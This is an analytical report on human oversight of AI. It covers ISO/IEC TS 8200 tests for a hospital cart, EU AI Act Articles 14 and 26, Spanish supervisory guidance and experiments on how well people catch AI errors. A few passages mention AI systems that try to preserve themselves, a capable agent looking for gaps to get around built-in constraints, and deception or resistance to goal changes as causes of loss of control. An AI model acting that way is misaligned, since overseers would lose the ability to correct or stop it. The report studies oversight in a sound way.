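Clause 8 covers the inception, design and development of a system. Its design section covers the approach, architecture, training data, risk management and safety-critical systems. The clause has no heading for deployment, operation or retirement, although ISO/IEC recommend in the free text that controllability be considered at every stage. The definitions begin with "ontology" and three terms about representing and combining knowledge, none of which appears in the free clauses. ISO's drafting rules allow a document to define only terms that it uses, so some later clause presumably discusses systems or controllers that work with explicit rules.

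### Deriving the tests

Clause 9 of ISO/IEC TS 8200 separates verification from validation. In engineering generally, verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether the system suits its intended use. Suppose the hospital's specification requires the cart to ask for help 8 metres before a junction. A cart that does so at 1.5 metres per second passes verification, but only validation would reveal that 8 metres was the wrong distance.

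The headings of clause 9 also divide verification into functional and non-functional testing. A functional test checks whether something happens, and a non-functional test checks how well, for example how fast or how reliably. ISO/IEC recommend in the free text that transitions to a target state go through verification and validation, but the tests themselves are in the paid part. For the cart, a tester could derive the functional ones from the public definitions:

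| Situation | What the tester should see |
|---|---|
| Nobody answers the request. | The cart stops before the junction. |
| The operator confirms but gives no command. | The cart's speed and direction stay the same. |
| The operator confirms and then steers. | The cart obeys the operator, and the on-board unit no longer steers. |
| The radio fails just before or just after the confirmation. | The cart brakes in both cases. |
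| Two operators confirm at once. | Only one of them gets the steering, and both can see which. |
| Someone presses the red button during the handover. | The cart stops at once. |
| The operator hands the cart back before the obstacle has gone. | The on-board unit refuses, and the operator keeps control. |

The second row tests the principle that a transfer applies no control. A tester could easily leave out the last row, because people tend to think of a handover as going from machine to person. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, returning control to the machine is also a transfer, and the machine needs a way to decline it.

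Non-functional tests would measure how long operators take. They should include tired operators, a weak radio signal and a loaded cart on a ramp, and they have to include a full fleet. With one cart and one operator who always needs exactly 7 seconds, every handover at 1 metre per second succeeds. With 20 carts, about a fifth of the requests are answered too late, because the operator is busy with another cart for longer than the one spare second. The automatic stop would then have to work 24 times an hour, which a test with a single cart would not reveal.

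So the stop needs stricter testing than the handover it backs up. If the stop failed once in 1,000 uses, this fleet would have a cart enter a junction uncontrolled about once every 42 hours of operation. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 stops in a row without a failure. Twenty stops without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

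Clause 9 ends with "retrospective validation". In the pharmaceutical industry, this term means using accumulated records to validate a process that is already in use. If ISO/IEC use the term the same way, the hospital would go through the cart's logs after some months and count late answers, automatic stops and refused handovers. This would also show whether a continuous learning system had drifted from its original test results.

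### Adoption, and little sign of use

Sweden adopted ISO/IEC TS 8200 unchanged, Britain issued it as a "published document", and Canada followed in 2026 with its own edition. The Canadian edition sells for about €166, so adoption has not made the later clauses easier to access.

Gostinfo's *Управляемость автоматизированных систем искусственного интеллекта* ("Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems", 2023), a catalogue entry, lists a preliminary Russian national standard based on the committee draft of TS 8200. Moscow State University and an institute for the information society prepared the standard. Russia published it in November 2023, four weeks before national bodies began voting on the final ISO/IEC draft, so a Russian company that follows it may be working from superseded wording. Russian has two words for "control", one for steering something and one for checking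 on it, and the translators used both in the scope. English uses "control" for both, though an operator who takes over steering the cart has a different job from one who only takes over watching it.

Evidence that anyone has designed or tested a product with TS 8200 is much harder to find. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, cites it, and *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) repeats its statement of scope. Being listed in a survey is weak evidence of use, because surveys of standards aim to be complete. Companies may use the specification without publishing their test reports, and it is only two and a half years old. Without reports of such use, the committee will have little evidence to consider when it decides whether to turn TS 8200 into a full standard. The Russian edition expires on 1 January 2027, so the decision to renew, replace or drop it will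 have to be made earlier.

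## 2021 to 2026: the human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Unlike TS 8200, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party check under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys. Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment or law enforcement, are also high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and some on the deployer, which uses it.

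### From expert guidelines to law

*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the duty from the EU's 2018 AI strategy to the text that negotiators had agreed by early 2024. The strategy called for AI systems that let people retrace the steps of a decision, though it did not use the term "human oversight".

In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI published its guidelines for trustworthy AI. The group distinguished between humans in the loop, on the loop and in command. It said that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. It also thought that human intervention in every decision would often be neither possible nor desirable.

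The Commission's White Paper of 2020 gave four examples of what oversight could look like:

- The output takes effect only after a person has reviewed and approved it.
- The output takes effect at once, but a person can review and change it afterwards.
- A person monitors the system while it runs and can intervene or switch it off.
- Designers build in limits, and the system hands the decision to a person when it reaches one.

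The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not prescribe any of these forms. It listed what an overseer must be able to do and left the method to the provider. The final text of 2024 keeps that approach but changes several details:

| Point | Proposal, 2021 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Overseers "fully" understand the system's capacities and limitations. | They "properly" understand the relevant ones. |
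| Proportion | Article 14 has no general test of proportion. | Measures match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. |
| Stopping | Overseers can interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. | The system also has to halt in a safe state. |
| Remote biometric identification | Two people confirm each match. | Two competent people confirm it separately, with an exception for the police and some other authorities. |

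Nobody could have met a requirement to "fully" understand a deep learning system, because such a system may have states that its designers have not identified. The European Parliament proposed "sufficient" understanding, and the negotiators settled on "properly".

The 2021 wording on stopping would have allowed a button that simply switched the system off. Griesel and Matschak mention AI that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation, where a sudden shutdown could be fatal. Parliament wanted a further exemption for cases in which human interference would increase the risk or impair performance, but the negotiators dropped it, which Griesel and Matschak find hard to understand. However, the final text requires the overseer's abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider still has some room to argue that a stop button would do harm.

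Parliament also wanted providers to warn overseers specifically about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The negotiators replaced this with a general duty on companies to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, weakened that duty too, so that companies only have to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy.

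### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's web page *Article 14*, which gives the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendments to the article's five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them during use. A company or a program cannot be the overseer.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use and from any misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applications has to plan for recruiters who might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such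 as those on data quality and accuracy.

Paragraph 3 requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants might hide the score until the recruiter has read the application, and state in the instructions how many applications one person should review in a day. Griesel and Matschak point out that the deployer can oversee the system less well if the provider chooses the wrong measures. They expect companies to use the automation levels in ISO/IEC 22989 to decide how much oversight is proportionate. The levels would be an uncertain guide, because a system's level can depend on who supervises it.

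Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give the people in charge of oversight:

- (a) to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias
- (c) to interpret the output correctly
- (d) to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) to intervene in the system, or interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state

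The Act doesn't define "safe state", and stopping everything can be unsafe even when the software controls no physical equipment. Suppose a public office uses an AI system to propose how much aid each family should receive. If halting the system also stops all payments, families may be unable to pay their rent. A safer halt would continue existing payments and send new applications to staff.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from a distance by their faces, paragraph 5 bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The second person adds less protection if both tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if each wrongly confirms one false match in five, both will confirm only one in 25 if their errors are independent, but still one in five if the same blurred photographs mislead them both.

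The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception can remove the check where a mistake would be most serious.

### The deployer's duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must use a high-risk system as its instructions direct, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. They must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used.

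Deployers must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it according to the instructions may create a risk, and they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Suspending use doesn't require a stop button, but the organisation has to be willing to do without the system for a while.

Authority is harder to verify than training, because an employee who is able to override the system may stop doing so if a manager questions every override. Article 26 does not set a minimum number of overseers, and Griesel and Matschak find it unclear whether a deployer may hire an outside firm to carry out the oversight. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

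Article 26 partly makes up for the exception to the two-person rule. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They do not need it when they are identifying a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects for someone solely on the system's output. At least one person therefore has to consider other evidence, even where no second person has to check the match.

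### Article 14 compared with TS 8200

Both texts cover intervention in AI systems, but they set different conditions.

| Question | AI Act | ISO/IEC TS 8200 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be the controller? | People with the competence, training and authority, whom the deployer appoints | An authorised human or another external agent, such as a program |
| What must be observable? | The system's relevant capacities and limitations, its operation and the meaning of its output | The system's states, well enough for the controller to control it |
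| What does stopping mean? | A halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define | A transition to another state, which designers classify as safe or unsafe |
| Who answers for failure? | The provider for the design and the deployer for its use, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to the specification |
| What proof is required? | Risk management records and technical documentation that assesses the oversight measures | Verification and validation, with examples of how to document the results |

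The entry on proof draws on *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article by VDE, a German electrical engineering association that sells advice on the subject.

A machine controlled only by another program can satisfy TS 8200 but not Article 14. Conversely, a person can override some systems that have no control point. For example, an official who reads a proposed aid payment and enters a different amount has overridden the system without needing to send it any instruction.

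Of the five abilities in paragraph 4, a control interface can fully provide only the means to stop the system and to override or reverse an output. It can display the system's current state, but overseers need test results and training to learn, for example, that the system misjudges families with irregular incomes. No interface can guarantee that overseers stay alert to their own automation bias.

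Human overseers also need time, which an interface cannot provide. Suppose two officials, each working 35 hours, review 1,200 aid proposals a week. They have three and a half minutes for each. If a proper check of a family's documents takes 15 minutes, they can check only 280 proposals, less than a quarter, even though the system lets them override all 1,200. Article 14 doesn't mention time, though the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires could include it.

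Neither text gives a right to people who merely encounter a system, such as a police officer faced with a stalled robot.

The AI Act comes closest to corrigibility in a recital, one of the explanatory passages before its articles. Griesel and Matschak report that, under this recital, oversight measures should ensure, where appropriate, that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its operator. They see this as an answer to AI systems that try to preserve themselves. VDE writes that providers "must" build in such constraints, which goes further than the recital, and recitals are not binding on their own. Soares and colleagues objected to penalties on the grounds that a capable agent with a reason to get around them would look for gaps, and the same objection would apply to these constraints.

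### How Spain's supervisor reads the duty

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, turned Article 14 into practical steps in a guide revised in December 2025. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus. It uses two invented cases as examples, an insulin pump and a system that proposes aid for families.

AESIA recommends that a person usually approve each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect. In its examples, a doctor validates each insulin dose and an official validates each payment. AESIA advises against leaving human review until afterwards, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. Prior approval was the first form of oversight in the White Paper, but Article 14 does not require it. AESIA calls later review "human on the loop", but the 2019 expert group used the phrase differently.

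Every system should also have a way to switch it off immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it. Its log should record what the system proposed and what the person decided. An auditor could then calculate how often officials change a proposal. A rate near zero could mean that the system is very accurate or that nobody is really checking.

To counter automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode. The provider adds a function that produces deliberate mistakes, such as a dose that does not fit the patient's blood values, and the deployer uses it to see whether staff notice them. If a doctor reviews 200 proposals that include 20 planted errors and catches 14 of them, the detection rate is 70%, but AESIA does not set a minimum rate.

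AESIA allows this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in real use could harm someone. People in a test may expect errors and look harder, so the result probably overstates how well they do in normal work. Airport security services avoid this problem by showing screeners images of fake weapons during normal work, which is safe because a false image does not hurt anyone.

The insulin example also shows the limits of approval in advance. It works for a pump that a patient refills with each approved dose. But some pumps already on the market adjust the dose automatically every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and no doctor could approve each change. Oversight of these pumps would have to rely on dose limits, alarms and periodic review. Such a pump also should not simply switch off when someone stops the AI, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill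 within hours without insulin. Reverting to a fixed dose set by the doctor would be safer.

The guide is less reliable on biometrics. It distinguishes "identification", a search through a whole population, from "recognition", a search within a limited group. The two-person check in Article 14(5) applies to both, and leaves out only systems that verify whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone checks its owner's face. A company that compares visitors with a list of 50 banned people could wrongly conclude from the guide that the check does not apply.

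The guide describes TS 8200 as an early-stage project, although ISO and IEC had published it 20 months earlier. AESIA and VDE both refer to the European draft standard 18229-1, while the later draft devoted to human oversight is prEN 18229-3.

### When the duty applies

Lawmakers originally planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for Annex I products. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed both dates, citing delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The dates for Articles 14 and 26 are now:

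| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use or on the market by then | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Such systems if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 therefore does not have to comply with Article 14 unless its design changes significantly. This gives providers an incentive to launch early and avoid redesigns. A system for a public office, such as the one that proposes aid, must comply by 2030 even if its design stays the same.

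The Omnibus also stopped the high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. If the hospital cart counts as machinery, its oversight requirements will come from the machinery regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft were already treated similarly, so a driverless taxi in the EU would get its oversight rules from vehicle law.

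### General-purpose models and loss of control

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because they have no single intended use. If a company builds a recruitment tool on such a model, Article 14 applies to the tool. An agent built on the same model to write software for a company may fall outside both annexes and have no oversight requirement.

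Providers of general-purpose models have had specific duties since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Developers that sign this chapter must always assess the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

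In the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception and resistance to changes of goal, the behaviour that corrigibility researchers study. Neither Article 14 nor the free part of TS 8200 mentions these causes. Under the Code, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risk and decide, by criteria it sets itself, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas Article 14 relies on a trained person to oversee each system.

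### Criticisms and replies

Griesel and Matschak doubt that such a flexible rule suits high-risk systems. When a provider manages risks, it only has to give "due consideration" to the knowledge it can expect of a deployer, and they think a reasonable guess would meet this duty. They would prefer measures that match the deployer's actual competence. They also criticise the lack of rules on when a person must approve an output in advance or watch in real time.

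The practical argument for flexibility is that the same article applies to insulin pumps, loan software and border control, and no single staffing rule would fit all of them. Standards and Commission guidelines are supposed to supply the detail, and the Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects for the guidelines. The argument depends on these documents arriving in time, and lawmakers postponed the duty partly because the standards were late.

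Griesel and Matschak also see a tension between close supervision and the reason companies buy such systems, which is to save money by automating decisions. Under the final text, a deployer can argue that oversight need only match the risk. But if the only oversight a company can afford is too weak for the risk of a particular use, Article 14 implies that the company should not use the system for that purpose, and few companies are likely to reach that conclusion on their own.

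A company could also appoint a person who approves everything. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests learning from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR already restricts decisions made solely by automated means, so companies have experience judging when human involvement counts. Gabriele Mazzini and Salvatore Scalzo, legal scholars whom Griesel and Matschak cite, also want oversight to be "meaningful rather than just a token gesture". The word "effectively" in Article 14 supports them, but the article gives no way to measure effectiveness.

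A more basic objection is that people may be poor overseers. Ho-Dac and Martinez note that human control can be counterproductive where a machine performs better, and that aviation has increasingly limited manual operation for safety reasons. Oversight is only one of the Act's safeguards, since providers must also meet requirements on data, accuracy and robustness, but Article 14 relies on people particularly for the risks that remain after these. Some of these will be errors that the provider's tests missed, and a reviewer with a few minutes for each case may also miss them.

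## Can people oversee AI systems? Experiments up to 2026

Researchers have long measured how well people catch a machine's errors, usually by giving them advice from the machine, some of it wrong, and recording how they used it. Many of the older results are about simple prediction tools. Even the 2026 studies mostly describe people working alongside an AI system rather than supervising one.

### Green's objection

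Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how people should oversee algorithms in government. He found three approaches:

- Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress human discretion, meaning that an official must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice.
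- Seven require "meaningful" human input from someone who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and weighs other information too.

Green argues that the evidence supports none of the three. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve each one. Discretion gives little protection because people tend to use it in the wrong cases. Police in London, for example, judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions made the opposite error, often detaining defendants whom a risk assessment tool had recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

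In his account, the requirements for meaningful input work little better. In the studies he reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. It causes omission errors, as when a doctor misses a tumour because the software did not flag it, and commission errors, as when a doctor treats a healthy patient because the software raised an alarm, despite a test showing the patient was healthy.

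Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green responds that a tool is pointless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, but exposes defendants to its errors if it is.

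Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who are meant to catch a system's errors. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the police leadership and the vendors responsible, since they chose to use it.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. They would have to show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let the algorithm decide almost alone, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

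His review has some counterexamples, such as staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors. But he also cites a 2020 study by Kiani and colleagues, in which pathologists classifying images of liver tumours did worse when an algorithm gave them wrong answers. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) consider the literature mixed. They cite studies in which operators found a machine's errors, and others that improved how people and machines divide a decision.

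In one such design, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the machine decides. If it has several, a person picks from them. On some tasks this made decisions more accurate. However, in the other 5% of cases the right answer is not in the set, so the person cannot choose it.

Green thinks some improvement is possible. One promising method is to require people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Sterz and colleagues add that this partly reduces the influence of the algorithm's suggestion, but that people like such systems less.

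### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Most of Green's evidence came from the criminal courts and from laboratory tasks. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, later tested whether professionals in recruitment and lending would correct an AI system that discriminated. The AI Act treats both fields as high-risk. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the study in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

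In February 2023, researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of job and loan applicants. In the job task, participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the loan task, they received 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and chose how many to return to the lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other data, while the "fair" models left both out. The generic models were more accurate, at about 91% against 84.5%, though the researchers did not check either kind on a separate test set. The generic models also strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

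That summer, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The screen showed how the AI graded each characteristic. The researchers had told the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

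The professionals hardly followed either system. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but as a group they earned no more than colleagues who received no advice.

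The AI still changed who the professionals chose. Without it, they favoured women over comparable men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and the generic AI put both women and Italians at a disadvantage. The discrimination affected the participants' choices even though they had a warning, an explanation and complete freedom to disagree.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, and no automation bias. But overseers who reject most of an AI's advice can still pass on its bias, so the direction in which the AI changes their decisions matters more here than how often they follow it. For example, if recruiters would choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs and the AI changes only five decisions, all in favour of the man, women get 47 of the jobs.

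The paper is less clear about selective reliance, the habit of following a machine when it agrees with you. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But their analysis found that participants' own preferences affected their choices equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Other researchers have reported the pattern more clearly. For example, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in 2023 that front-line public officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement.

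Interviews with 13 participants suggest why professionals might not act on a warning. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer rules on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The experiment gave them no such feedback, and the stakes were small, as recruiters earned about €6 on average. A recruiter who risks a discrimination claim might be more careful, or might defer to the AI to be able to justify the decision.

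### The average of hundreds of experiments

The results of single experiments depend heavily on their set-up, so researchers also pool them. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined over 100 studies and compared people working with AI to the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It did better where people alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI alone outperformed people.

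Most of the AI in those studies could not generate text or images. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), based on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The two reviews share almost no studies but give similar results:

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
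| People with AI against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

A g of 0.53 means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. So AI helps people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone than both did together. Companies often buy an AI system because it outperforms their staff, and the pooled results suggest that adding a person to such a system lowers average performance.

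These figures are weaker evidence about oversight than they look. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any particular job. In many of the tasks, people used AI to write or solve something, and nobody was assigned to supervise. An average score also counts all mistakes equally, but an overseer who adds several small errors may be worth having if she prevents one disaster.

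The update also finds that people gained more from AI when it explained itself, which seems to contradict Green. Both findings may hold, because an explanation that makes people follow a usually correct AI will raise their scores even if it does not help them notice when the AI is wrong. People and AI also did better when they divided the work into sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these patterns are exploratory, because features such as explanations tend to occur together with others. Their review covers only peer-reviewed studies, which are usually published well after the AI they tested was released, so its average probably describes weaker models than those of late 2026.

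### What an overseer needs

If oversight sometimes works and sometimes fails, it would help to know what makes the difference. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions, which an overseer has to meet together:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that does not work gives none.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
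- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that her mind wanders may lack it.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

The deputy in Dallas at first lacked causal power over the stalled taxi. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had causal power, because they made the choice, and they knew that the AI might discriminate. If they failed a condition, it was probably the last one, fitting intentions, because their pay rewarded picking the strongest applicant. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, which arises when the person who uses an AI system to do a job must also check it for unfairness.

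They also hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing the risk if and only if she meets the first three conditions. This partly answers Green's worry about scapegoats. An agency that gives an official two minutes per case has denied her epistemic access, so it cannot fairly blame her for what she misses.

Making overseers answer for their decisions may make them more attentive, but it may also discourage them from overriding the system if each override requires a report. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on work design research and suggests that people oversee better if they find the job meaningful and identify with it. None of these publications establishes how much knowledge or attention is enough for a given job. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

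A 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, led to a more practical framework. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets it out with three levels of success. The least demanding is a handover, as in the driving experiments. The next is error detection, in which a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. The pooled experiments show that synergy is rare, but Article 14 aims to reduce risk, and better error detection can do that without synergy.

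For error detection to work, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must then be able to act and have enough time to do so. Gaube and colleagues turned these points into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

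They also recommend several layers of oversight. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects individual reports, while a safety officer watches for trends over weeks. Some faults show up only in the trend. For example, a loan officer who reviews one refusal at a time cannot see that the system refuses women twice as often as men.

The layers matter most for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several agents interact. In *AutoAnalysis*, for example, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to screen 15,495 records, read the papers that passed and extract the numbers, which was too much for three authors to follow step by step. They checked 30 papers at each stage and had an AI system from a different model family check more. Even if they found no errors in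 30 papers, the error rate could still be almost 10%. They acknowledge that their checks were small and that models from different families may make similar mistakes.

### Oversight as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who check AI outputs. Psychologists commonly use this theory to describe how people look for something rare and hard to see, such as a weapon in an X-ray image. It separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their readiness to raise the alarm.

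Each output gives the overseer some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs tend to arouse more than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. The overseer intervenes when her suspicion exceeds a threshold, which leads to four possible results:

| | She intervenes | She lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The output is correct | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

An overseer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance in standard deviations between their average suspicion of wrong outputs and of correct ones. Better training or clearer information can raise it. Moving the threshold at which they flag an output only trades misses for false alarms.

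When an AI system makes few errors, a human reviewer can introduce more errors than she corrects. In an invented example, a system classifies 1,000 brain scans as showing bleeding or not and gets 20 of them wrong. A radiologist with a d′ of 2 reviews them all and reverses the results she judges to be wrong. If she sets her threshold halfway between the two averages, she has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. She therefore corrects about 17 of the 20 errors but also reverses about 157 of the 980 correct results.

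The threshold that minimises mistakes depends on how common errors are. For two bell curves of equal width, it lies this far above the halfway point:

```
shift = ln(correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) ÷ d′

ln(980 ÷ 20) ÷ 2 = 1.95 standard deviations
```

| Reviewer | AI errors corrected | Correct results reversed | Wrong results afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| d′ = 2, halfway threshold | 16.8 | 156.8 | 160 |
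| d′ = 2, best threshold | 3.4 | 1.6 | about 18 |
| d′ = 3, best threshold | 11.6 | 2.5 | about 11 |

With the best threshold for her skill, the radiologist catches only 17% of the AI's errors. An auditor might diagnose automation bias, but the radiologist could not make fewer mistakes by intervening more often. Only higher sensitivity would help much. The table also suggests why people do worse when they check an AI that is better than they are. At the halfway threshold, this radiologist is wrong in 16% of cases regardless of the AI's error rate. Her checking would roughly halve the errors of an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, but would multiply by eight the errors of one that is wrong 2% of the time.

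So far the example treats every mistake as equally harmful. If missing an AI error does ten times as much harm as reversing a correct result, the best threshold is lower. The radiologist then corrects about 12 errors and reverses about 36 correct results. Wrong results increase, but total harm falls by about 40%.

A designer can also make false alarms less harmful. Suppose the radiologist can only send a result to a senior colleague for a second look, not reverse it. At the halfway threshold she refers about 174 scans, which contain 17 of the 20 errors. Her 157 false alarms now take up some of the colleague's time but do not harm patients as long as he judges them correctly. This is one argument for spreading oversight over several people. The example also shows that a hit rate means little without knowing what an intervention does.

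Langer and colleagues extend the model to unfair outputs, which are harder to detect because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Two overseers with different standards will disagree about which cases are hits, even if they notice the same things.

### Checklist or performance test

A company that must show that its human oversight is effective can document its arrangements or measure their results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods with checklists at one end and experiments at the other.

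An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that the overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. This is quick and inexpensive, and it can reveal a missing control or an untrained employee, but it cannot show that anyone catches errors. The recruiters who used the generic AI would have passed much of such a checklist, since they had a warning, an explanation of each grade and the power to disagree.

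In a performance test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they detect and whether they override the right outputs. Researchers can also compare two interfaces, or trained and untrained staff. Green demands something similar before an agency may use an algorithm, and drafters of European standards have adopted the idea in a clause on testing for automation bias. Such tests need people who know how to run experiments. A result for one hospital may not hold in another, and nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

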